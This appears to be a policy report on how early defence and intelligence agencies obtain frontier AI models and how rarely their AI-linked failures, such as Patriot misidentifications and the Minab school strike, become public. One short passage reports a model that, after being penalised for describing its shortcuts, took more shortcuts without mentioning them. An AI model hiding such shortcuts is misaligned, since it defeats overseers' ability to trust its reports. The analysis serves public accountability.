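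Copies of an AI model also share their faults more completely than chips from one factory do. A developer that learns of a fault from one user can therefore correct it for every user, but thousands of copies can also make the same mistake on the same day. The engineers' rule about hidden defects would still be useful. A single failure of a kind that tests usually miss should worry a buyer more than several failures of a kind that tests reliably catch.

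NASA also cared more about the computer's reliability than about getting it early, despite its deadline, and a failure could have killed astronauts in full public view. A military that fears falling behind a rival may choose speed instead. The detailed record of defects comes from Apollo, a civilian programme whose engineers could speak at conferences, so it is weaker evidence of what an intelligence agency or the buyer of a nuclear missile would disclose.

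The government also had influence over chip makers because it was almost their only customer. It does not have that position with AI developers. Its influence over chip makers faded as soon as other buyers appeared. According to Laws, by the mid-1960s Burroughs alone was planning to buy 20 million chips from Fairchild for its commercial computers, and the leading manufacturers had become less interested in Apollo's exacting orders. Philco, which wanted to get back into the semiconductor business, agreed to set up a dedicated production line and made most of the chips for the second version of Apollo's computer. Apollo kept its standards, but the largest manufacturers no longer had much reason to learn from them, and corrections on Philco's line were less likely to improve the chips that other customers bought.

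A later programme shows how the same government could keep knowledge from spreading. By 1973 the government was buying only 6% of US semiconductors by value, and the military was finding it hard to get the most advanced chips. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop its own, which eventually cost nearly $1 billion. Slomovic reports that the department restricted commercial use of both the chips and the new manufacturing methods, for fear that the Soviet Union would copy them. The armed forces were slow to use the chips. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting them, and the contractors blamed weapons managers who did not want to risk untried technology.

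## Whether military and intelligence agencies get new AI first

In 1962 the US government was the chip industry's only customer, so nobody had to ask whether it was ahead. The leading AI models are commercial products with hundreds of millions of users, and a government agency that wants one early may have to persuade the developer and then its own security officials. Four tests help to show whether a suspected early buyer really has a head start:

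1. Will it pay more than others for the same work? The best evidence is a price per task. Failing that, look at the money it has committed, because a buyer may never spend a contract's maximum value.
2. Can it obtain the model before others? Compare the date its staff first used the model with the dates for the developer's partners and the public.
3. Can it put the model to work? Staff who handle secret files need the model on a secret network.
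4. At what scale does it use the model? A dozen specialists and a million clerks create very different degrees of dependence.

An agency with early access and a working system has a head start even if it pays nothing extra, whereas willingness to pay more provides at most the head start calculated by the price formula. The United States is the best-documented case, and its agencies differ greatly in whether they get new AI first.

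### What the Pentagon has paid

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won its contract a month earlier, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department initially committed just under $2 million. The procurement-data site HigherGov still listed a total of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, 1% of the maximum. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI for $3.5 million, according to another HigherGov entry. These are only two agreements, and purchases through cloud companies or from classified budgets could add a lot to this spending.

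Even the full $200 million would have been a small order for OpenAI. It was 2% of the company's annualized revenue in June 2025, which was $10 billion according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. By the end of November 2026, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), and $200 million was 0.4% of that.

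A small total doesn't show that a buyer cares about price, though. An agency that spent $2 million on 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, when companies would pay only $10 a task, would be insensitive to price even though it needed few tasks done. Officials' choices between cheap and expensive ways of getting the same work done are better evidence.

The public evidence suggests that government buyers pay attention to cost, as ordinary buyers do. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the department should lower inference costs by choosing models of the right size for each job. He also said that the department, like industry, was short of computing capacity. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases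 for federal agencies, has arranged discounted prices for ChatGPT that will hold for more than two years.

The Pentagon as a whole therefore does not seem willing to pay "any price" for new AI, though a small team that searches for weaknesses in a rival's networks might be. Reports about such teams cover who had permission to use a model but not its price, so the question remains open for the agencies where it matters most.

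### The developer's staff come before any buyer

The first people to use a new model work for the company that made it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

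A developer's employees don't pay the market price for a new model, and they can start using it before it has one. Their use costs the company the computing, plus whatever it could have earned by selling that computing to customers. The developer would therefore have a head start even if every government agency weighed cost as carefully as a small business does. The formula can't show how long the head start lasts, because the developer decides when it ends. In June 2026, when most customers were still waiting for Anthropic's Mythos, the company had already finished training a successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

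A government can interrupt even this access. On 12 June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### How the NSA got Mythos before the public

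Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave a version called Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using Mythos Preview. One said that use was spreading within the Defense Department.

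Two anonymous sources are thin evidence, and the NSA did not respond to Axios, but later accounts are consistent with what the sources said. The Next Web relayed an Associated Press report in which a US official said that intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems and found flaws within hours. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes how the NSA started with its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and then, according to the Financial Times, began exploring how Mythos could help with offensive operations. It is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in a live operation.

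Anthropic chose who could use the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the NSA outbid anyone. Other agencies had to ask for access, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was still discussing terms on their behalf in mid-April. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access on 21 April. CISA belongs to the same rich government as the NSA, so "the government" is too broad a category for the second test.

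The White House also objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without making the model less useful to the government. Anthropic told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint". If officials did worry about computing power, they were using political pressure to protect the government's share of a scarce resource, and the effect on the companies left waiting would be much the same as if the government had outbid them.

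The public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). That was 63 days after Anthropic disclosed Mythos, so the selected users had a lead of about nine weeks in general work such as long programming jobs. Their lead in finding software weaknesses lasted longer, because Fable 5 has safeguards against such use and Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, stayed restricted.

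Nine weeks is much less than the two to three years the formula gives a buyer willing to pay a hundred times the ordinary limit. But the nine weeks came from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, so the two figures measure different things.

### The order of access in mid-2026

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in a similar sequence. It previewed the model with the government for about a month, then on 26 June opened it to around 20 companies the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The administration lifted the restrictions by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), though a White House official disputed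 that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval.

| Who | Anthropic's Mythos class | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Before 7 April | Before late May |
| Government | NSA reportedly using it in April | Previews from about late May |
| Selected partners | About 40 organisations in April | About 20 companies on 26 June |
| Public | 9 June, with safeguards | After officials lifted the limits, by 8 July |

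Selected partners sometimes include government agencies. The NSA was reportedly one of the 40 organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, while Fable 5 remained off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A large bank on the list was therefore five days ahead of a small bank that wasn't.

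Two releases are a weak basis for a rule, so the dates are worth checking again for any later model. Both models worried officials because of their hacking abilities, and a model without such abilities might go on sale everywhere at once. The request to OpenAI was also the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

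### When testing a model becomes using it

A month of government previews may not give agencies a month's head start, because testing a model is different from using it. In *pre-release testing*, officials examine a model to find out what it can do and how it fails. An agency uses a model when it gives the model its own work and acts on the results. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the agency would lose if the developer withdrew the model. Testers would have to stop a study, while users would have to do their jobs without help they had come to expect.

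Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours testing the model by trying to get around its safeguards. The exercise on classified networks is harder to categorise because officials called it a test. But the agencies were using Mythos to test their own networks and wanted the list of flaws for their own purposes, so the exercise counts as use of the model.

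British counterparts of the NSA have said that they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, according to Axios. The institute's involvement alone therefore doesn't show that a government is only testing a model.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, could widen this channel in the United States. The Federal Register printed it under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement that works in these steps:

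1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model's hacking abilities, measured on classified tests, make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get it next.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

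Under the order, the government's 30 days of access end when the partners get the model, so its lead over the public is longer than 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) leaves out the partners and describes 30 days of access before the public. If Anthropic had given the government Mythos 30 days before the other organisations, and had then kept to its actual dates, the government would have had the model 93 days before the public.

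An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology, and the White House shortened the period after industry complained. The final text also rules out mandatory licensing. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers still control release dates and the government has no veto.

The order doesn't settle whether an agency may use a model for its own work during the 30 days. It makes access subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements but doesn't set them out, so the answer depends on what each developer and the government agree to. These terms are important because the NSA's director decides which models the arrangement covers, and the agency has obvious uses for a model that is good at hacking. Written terms that limit the agency to evaluating the model, with separate staff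 and no connection to operational systems, would keep the 30 days from becoming a head start. Without such terms, the agency could begin using the model for its own work on the first day.

### Getting a model onto a military network

Most of the military is in no position to exploit 30 days. Pentagon leaders have been trying to catch up with the public.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI acceleration strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He complained about "models that are months or years old" and ordered officials to make the latest ones available within 30 days of their public release. Staff could still get new models up to a month later than paying customers. He made the 30-day target a main criterion for buying models and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed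 by statute. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that month that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Five months later Trump signed a broader directive for military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 2(a) requires them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Section 4(a) gives them 120 days to change their buying procedures, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. By then the NSA had reportedly been using Mythos for weeks. This is consistent with the gap, because a few specialists could be ahead of the public while most of their colleagues were behind it.

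Pentagon staff could first use ChatGPT on the department's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, on 31 August 2026, nearly four years after its public release. The platform had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT would follow. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the 203-day wait after that announcement to months of security testing. xAI's Grok became available on the platform on the same day as ChatGPT.

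Both products had to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest standard for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The first version of the military's ChatGPT offered chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to follow. In September, at the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department would also put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Most staff with classified work, then, did not yet have the newest commercial models for it.

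ChatGPT's seven-month delay is probably a poor guide to the next one. Security officials have now approved the service, and a new model inside an approved service may need less checking than a new supplier does. A test of Hegseth's target should compare a particular model's release date with the date that model appears on GenAI.mil, rather than the date the brand first arrived there.

*Security accreditation*, the approval that software needs before it may run on a government network, delays large groups more than small ones. Intelligence agencies had Mythos working against classified systems by June, while a logistics clerk was still waiting for ChatGPT. The agencies had it even though the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. A long accreditation queue is therefore good evidence that most of an army gets new AI late, but not that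 its most specialised units do.

### How many people use it

Once a model is on the network, its use can spread fast. Mazol said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in January 2025, mostly models built in-house. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Earlier that year, staff had built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to help with their jobs.

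More than half of the workforce tried the platform in its first nine months. That is quick for an organisation of this size, and it supports Sullivan's claim that the military has reasons to hurry. It also shows how a late buyer can become dependent soon after it starts.

Most military work is unclassified and consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with the military's use of ChatGPT cited in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An error in a travel form is the sort of small failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from before they trust a system with anything serious. But the department planned to work on serious tasks at the same time. Hegseth's strategy listed seven priority projects, which included both GenAI.mil and agents for managing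 battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", with a first demonstration of the agents due within six months.

The NSA's result on the fourth test is unknown because there is no public count of its users or tasks. A few dozen people could do a great deal with a model that finds flaws in hours.

### China, Israel and Ukraine

Evidence on other countries is older and patchier, and little of it concerns early access to the best models. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, November 2024) describes a system that researchers linked to China's army presented in June 2024. They had adapted a model that Meta first released in February 2023, well behind what the public could use by then. Chinese companies now make strong models, and this example doesn't show how early the army gets them.

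Israel's army rapidly increased its use of commercial AI once it was at war. In *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (February 2025), the Associated Press found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the attack of 7 October 2023. Companies could buy the same kind of service, so the army's use stood out for its scale and its purpose, which included sorting intelligence to help select targets.

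Ukraine is the clearest case of a military that adopted AI early without being rich. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes drones that use small AI models on cheap chips to steer themselves towards a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The models cost little to run, and Ukraine's forces adopted them early because the need was urgent and they could test each version in combat.

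## Where failures first occur and whether the public learns of them

An agency that uses a model for serious work before companies do will probably also be the first to see it fail at that work, unless the developer's own staff already have. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse causes harm or nearly does. During the agency's head start, outsiders can learn from an incident only if someone at the agency or the developer tells them about it, or if the harm is too visible to hide.

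### From first use to public knowledge

The number of failures the public can expect to hear of is

$$E = N \times f \times p_n \times p_d$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people use the system, and $f$ is the share of uses in which it fails. $p_n$ is the chance that someone notices a failure, and $p_d$ is the chance that a noticed failure becomes public.

In this invented example, an agency uses a system 200,000 times in a year, and the system fails once in 10,000 uses, or 20 times. Staff notice half of those failures, and one in 20 of the noticed failures becomes public, so the public hears of 0.5 failures on average. The second column gives invented numbers for a commercial product that fails at the same rate.

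| | Agency | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Failures, at one in 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Failures that someone notices, at one in two | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that becomes public | One in 20 | One in two |
| Failures the public hears of | 0.5 | 500 |

The public hears of a thousand times as many failures of the commercial product as of the agency's. Heavier use accounts for a factor of 100 and greater openness for a factor of 10. The public could expect to hear of only one agency failure even if the agency noticed every one, but of five if it disclosed half of those it noticed.

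If an average of 0.5 failures become public in a year, there is a 61% chance that the public hears of none that year, assuming each one comes to light independently. Only one failure in 40 becomes public in this example, so even if an agency had 120 failures, there would be a 5% chance that none became public.

Some failures are much more visible than others. People notice when a missile brings down a friendly aircraft, but a wrong name in an intelligence summary may go unnoticed for years. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of failure is better than using one average.

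### Why secret and military work is different

A system is likely to fail more often in war than in tests, because an enemy is trying to make it fail. The enemy may jam radio links, disguise vehicles and change its habits once it learns what a sensor detects. The developer can imitate some of this in tests, but the enemy can keep changing tactics after the tests end.

Military and intelligence failures are also harder to notice. A customer who gets the wrong bill usually complains, but an air force that bombs the wrong house may never send anyone to look. Sullivan writes that people in this position tend to see what they expect to see, and that military researchers traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Similarly, if an intelligence agency's model wrongly marks an intercepted message as harmless, perhaps nobody will read that message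 again.

Someone who does notice a failure has reasons to keep quiet. The details may be classified, and a commander who has reported a success won't want to correct the report. Sullivan describes institutional and political pressure to call a decision correct when the evidence is ambiguous. He also notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes on some special initiatives, so outsiders may not know that a system exists, let alone that it failed.

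Ukraine shows that a military can be good at noticing failures without telling the public about them. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports defence technology, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine" in which foreign companies try out weapons at the front. According to Sullivan, the companies get performance data in real time and almost immediate comments from soldiers and engineers, without waiting months for testing permits. A manufacturer can therefore find and correct a fault quickly. If the weapon fails before the fault is corrected, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed, and the arrangement doesn't require the company to warn anyone except its customer.

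### The Patriot missile in 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that uses radar and software to identify incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery, believing it belonged to the enemy.

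The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined what went wrong. The software had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The board's task force identified three main weaknesses:

- The electronic system that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly "performed very poorly".
- Patriot batteries had poor links to other radars and command systems, so a crew could be almost alone in judging what was on its screen.
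- The batteries worked largely automatically, and the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

The automatic setting made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have little time to think. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. Two aircraft were lost, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Since many batteries could observe the same aircraft, the task force put the number of possible observations in the millions. A test with a few thousand friendly aircraft could easily have missed the problem.

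Before the deaths, the identification system had done badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Crews had also seen targets that did not exist, according to a CBS report quoted by The Register (2004). People inside the military can know about a failure for years without correcting it, so their knowledge is a poor substitute for outside pressure.

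The deaths became public almost immediately. Within a month, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* named the Tornado's crew and quoted the Pentagon's former testing director asking why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. A television reporter was with the battery that the American pilot attacked. The official explanation took much longer. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army and US Central Command, which ran the war, were still investigating in July 2003 and had released no reports.

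The Army's December 2004 announcement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, opens with nine successful interceptions out of nine. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. It finished its work in June 2004, but SpaceNews reports that the public summary did not appear online until early March 2005, more than 23 months after the Tornado was lost. The full report was classified.

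Patriot ran on rules that engineers had written, so the case can't show how often a modern AI model fails. It is better evidence of how a military handles the failure of an automatic system. Conditions for disclosure were also close to ideal, because the victims were allied aircrew and journalists were nearby. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes how the military barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, which it did before publishing the explanation.

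### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army used two AI tools, Lavender and Habsora (also called "the Gospel"), to help identify targets in Gaza. According to Sullivan, the tools raised the number of targets the army identified there from about 50 a year to about 100 a day.

That is a 730-fold increase, so the same error rate would produce 730 times as many mistakes. Suppose one target in a thousand is a mistake. There would be one mistake every 20 years at 50 targets a year, but one every ten days at 100 a day, even though the tools were no less accurate than the people they helped. The real error rate could be far higher or lower.

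In March 2026, more than two years after the war began, Sullivan wrote that the tools' performance was unknown and hotly debated, and that he saw no way for outsiders to settle the matter. To measure the error rate, an investigator would need the list of people and buildings the tools selected, the evidence for each, and a reliable account of who was there. The army holds the first two, but the third may no longer exist if a bomb destroyed the building. Nobody can therefore say how many civilians died because the software was wrong and how many died because an officer approved a strike he knew would kill bystanders.

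A count of failures would also miss some of the harm. Under the laws of war, an attacker weighs the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage separately for each strike. As Sullivan points out, a tool that finds many more lawful targets can therefore increase total civilian deaths, even if it never makes a mistake and every strike is legal.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

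Investigators have reportedly found a familiar kind of failure, outdated target data. The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. Officers at Central Command used the old data to set the coordinates for the strike, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Futurism. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note was missed because the military's systems were not connected.

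There is much less agreement about what AI contributed. The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to help officers choose targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. So Maven was probably involved somewhere in the Minab strike, but this doesn't show that it suggested the school as a target.

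Reports conflict on whether Anthropic's Claude, which supplies some of Maven's abilities, suggested targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since the New York Times' sources said that Claude helped Maven identify "points of interest", which an officer might or might not turn into targets. As of a CBS News report in March, the Pentagon had not explained how it was using AI in the operation.

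Several people with relevant experience think AI was not the cause. Former military officials told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had supplied Maven with outdated information. Law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that "a human made that final call, not Claude". Even if he is right, that person could have relied on a bad AI recommendation.

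O'Connor, however, refers to media reports in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The claim about reliance on AI is an allegation, because the Pentagon has published no finding about it. The inquiry was reportedly examining whether any AI model was at fault. There is fairly strong evidence that the data were out of date and good evidence that the US military used Claude in the war, but no public proof that an error by Claude or Maven led to the attack on the school.

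AI could still have contributed without malfunctioning. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That is not how long anyone had to check a target, because many teams were working at once and may have prepared their targets long before. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot shootings, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of mistake. However, software that compared new satellite images with old ones, or found the analyst's note, might have saved the school.

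To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish where the target came from, which records the software could search, and how long a person spent checking the site. An outside expert could then tell whether AI had suggested the school as a target, failed to flag it, or played no part.

### Nine months without a published finding

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had done it. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The probable cause became public through a leak eleven days after the strike, when the New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. A US official confirmed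 to The Washington Post (2026) that the evidence pointed that way.

The military had opened a formal investigation by 12 March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the subsequent delay to mistakes that went back years and needed further examination, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. That may be true, since a fault in a target database could affect many other sites, but it doesn't explain why the military could not publish a partial account.

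In July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he released them. In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, 271 days after the strike.

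Few military failures are as visible as a strike on a school. There were bodies, witnesses, video and satellite images, and journalists could investigate without the Pentagon's help. If the same outdated record had led to a strike on an empty building, the public would probably never have heard about the error.

### What the incident databases can count

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and both include military or intelligence cases. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Patriot shootings, with an article from The Register among its sources. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry on the NSA's use of Mythos, titled *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

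The OECD entry describes how unauthorised people got access to Mythos through a contractor, while the NSA and other agencies kept using the model. The monitor classes this as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, because the press coverage described no actual harm. An AI system used news articles to write the summary and the reasons for the classification. If something had gone wrong inside the NSA and no journalist had found out, the classification would be the same.

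Both entries depend on the press, so a failure has to get through every step of the chain before either database can include it. Comparing the number of military and commercial entries therefore can't show which kind of use is safer. The databases also don't record how often people used each system without trouble, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them alone. Two entries are too few to judge the databases' coverage, but a researcher could test it by listing military failures from court records, parliamentary inquiries and local news, then checking how many the databases contain.

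### When failures come out sooner

Many failures of the leading models become public without an agency's involvement. Developers find some in their own tests. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model for writing about the shortcuts it took. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other failures emerge in ordinary use.

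This matters for the head start because agencies mostly use models that companies can also buy, or soon will be able to. If a model tends to invent sources, the public will discover it whether or not an agency admits it was misled. Public use is less likely to reveal faults that depend on the agency's own data and equipment. For example, public use of Claude would not have revealed that a target list still included a school. It also can't reveal anything about a model during the months when only the agency has it, or about a version the developer sells without the usual safeguards.

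In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also quickly disclosed a discovery, after first telling the US government. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announced this on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

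Organizations can evidently warn the public fairly promptly while keeping the details secret. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they told the public that a problem existed and brought forward their own switch to safer cryptography. Banks and software makers could start preparing without waiting for the details. After an AI failure, an agency could similarly describe the type of fault and the precaution to take without revealing the operation in which it happened.

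The case is still a weak guide to what an agency would do with its own failures. The models had worked well, and the weakness was in someone else's cryptography. The companies made the discovery, so they could choose to announce it, and they could have been blamed if they had stayed silent and criminals had found the same weakness. An agency that makes such a discovery may prefer to use it against a rival. The public also doesn't know how long the government had known, so three days is only the time between the NSA's warning and the companies' announcement.

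### Whether the news comes in time

Disclosure helps other buyers most if it comes before they start to depend on the system. If $H$ is the head start, $t$ is the time from the agency's first use to the first serious failure, and $D$ is the delay before the public gets a useful explanation, then ordinary buyers have

$$T = H - t - D$$

in which to act on it. A negative answer means that they started using the system before they heard.

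Suppose the head start is 24 months and the first serious failure comes after three months. If the explanation takes another 23 months, as it did with Patriot, it arrives two months after companies have started. If a leak comes eleven days after the failure, as in Minab, companies have more than 20 months to prepare. If the head start is only nine weeks, like the one selected users of Mythos had over the public, even a failure on the first day would have to be explained within those nine weeks to help companies prepare.

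A fast leak helps other users less if it leaves out what they need to know. Other armed forces could learn from the March 2026 reports to check the age of their target data. But the reports didn't establish whether Claude had made a mistake, so a company that uses Claude couldn't learn from them what to correct. The agency could also tell the developer about a failure in private, and the developer could then fix the model before it went on general sale. That would protect later buyers even if the public never heard of the failure, but only the agency and the developer would know whether it had happened.

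## Which public AI laws stop at national security

A law can force an organisation to disclose a failure it would rather keep quiet. Most public AI laws don't require this of armed forces or intelligence agencies, but some still bind the companies that supply them. Whether a law applies often depends on whether it regulates a use of AI or the model itself.

Legal duties on the use of an AI model fall on whoever uses it, while duties on the model itself fall on its developer. Suppose a company sells the same model to hospitals and an intelligence agency. A law might require a hospital to test the model before doctors rely on it, but if the law exempts national security, the agency can skip that test. The developer might also have to publish its safety results. The agency's exemption doesn't remove that duty, because the company also sells the model to hospitals. If the company had built the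 model only for the agency, it might have no duties at all.

To find out whether a law covers a case, look in its text for the answers to these questions:

1. Does the duty fall on the developer, the seller or the user?
2. Does the exemption cover a whole model or product, or only one use of it?
3. Is the model large enough, and its developer rich enough, for the law to apply?
4. Which events does someone have to report, and would that person know about them?
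5. Is the duty in force yet?

### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

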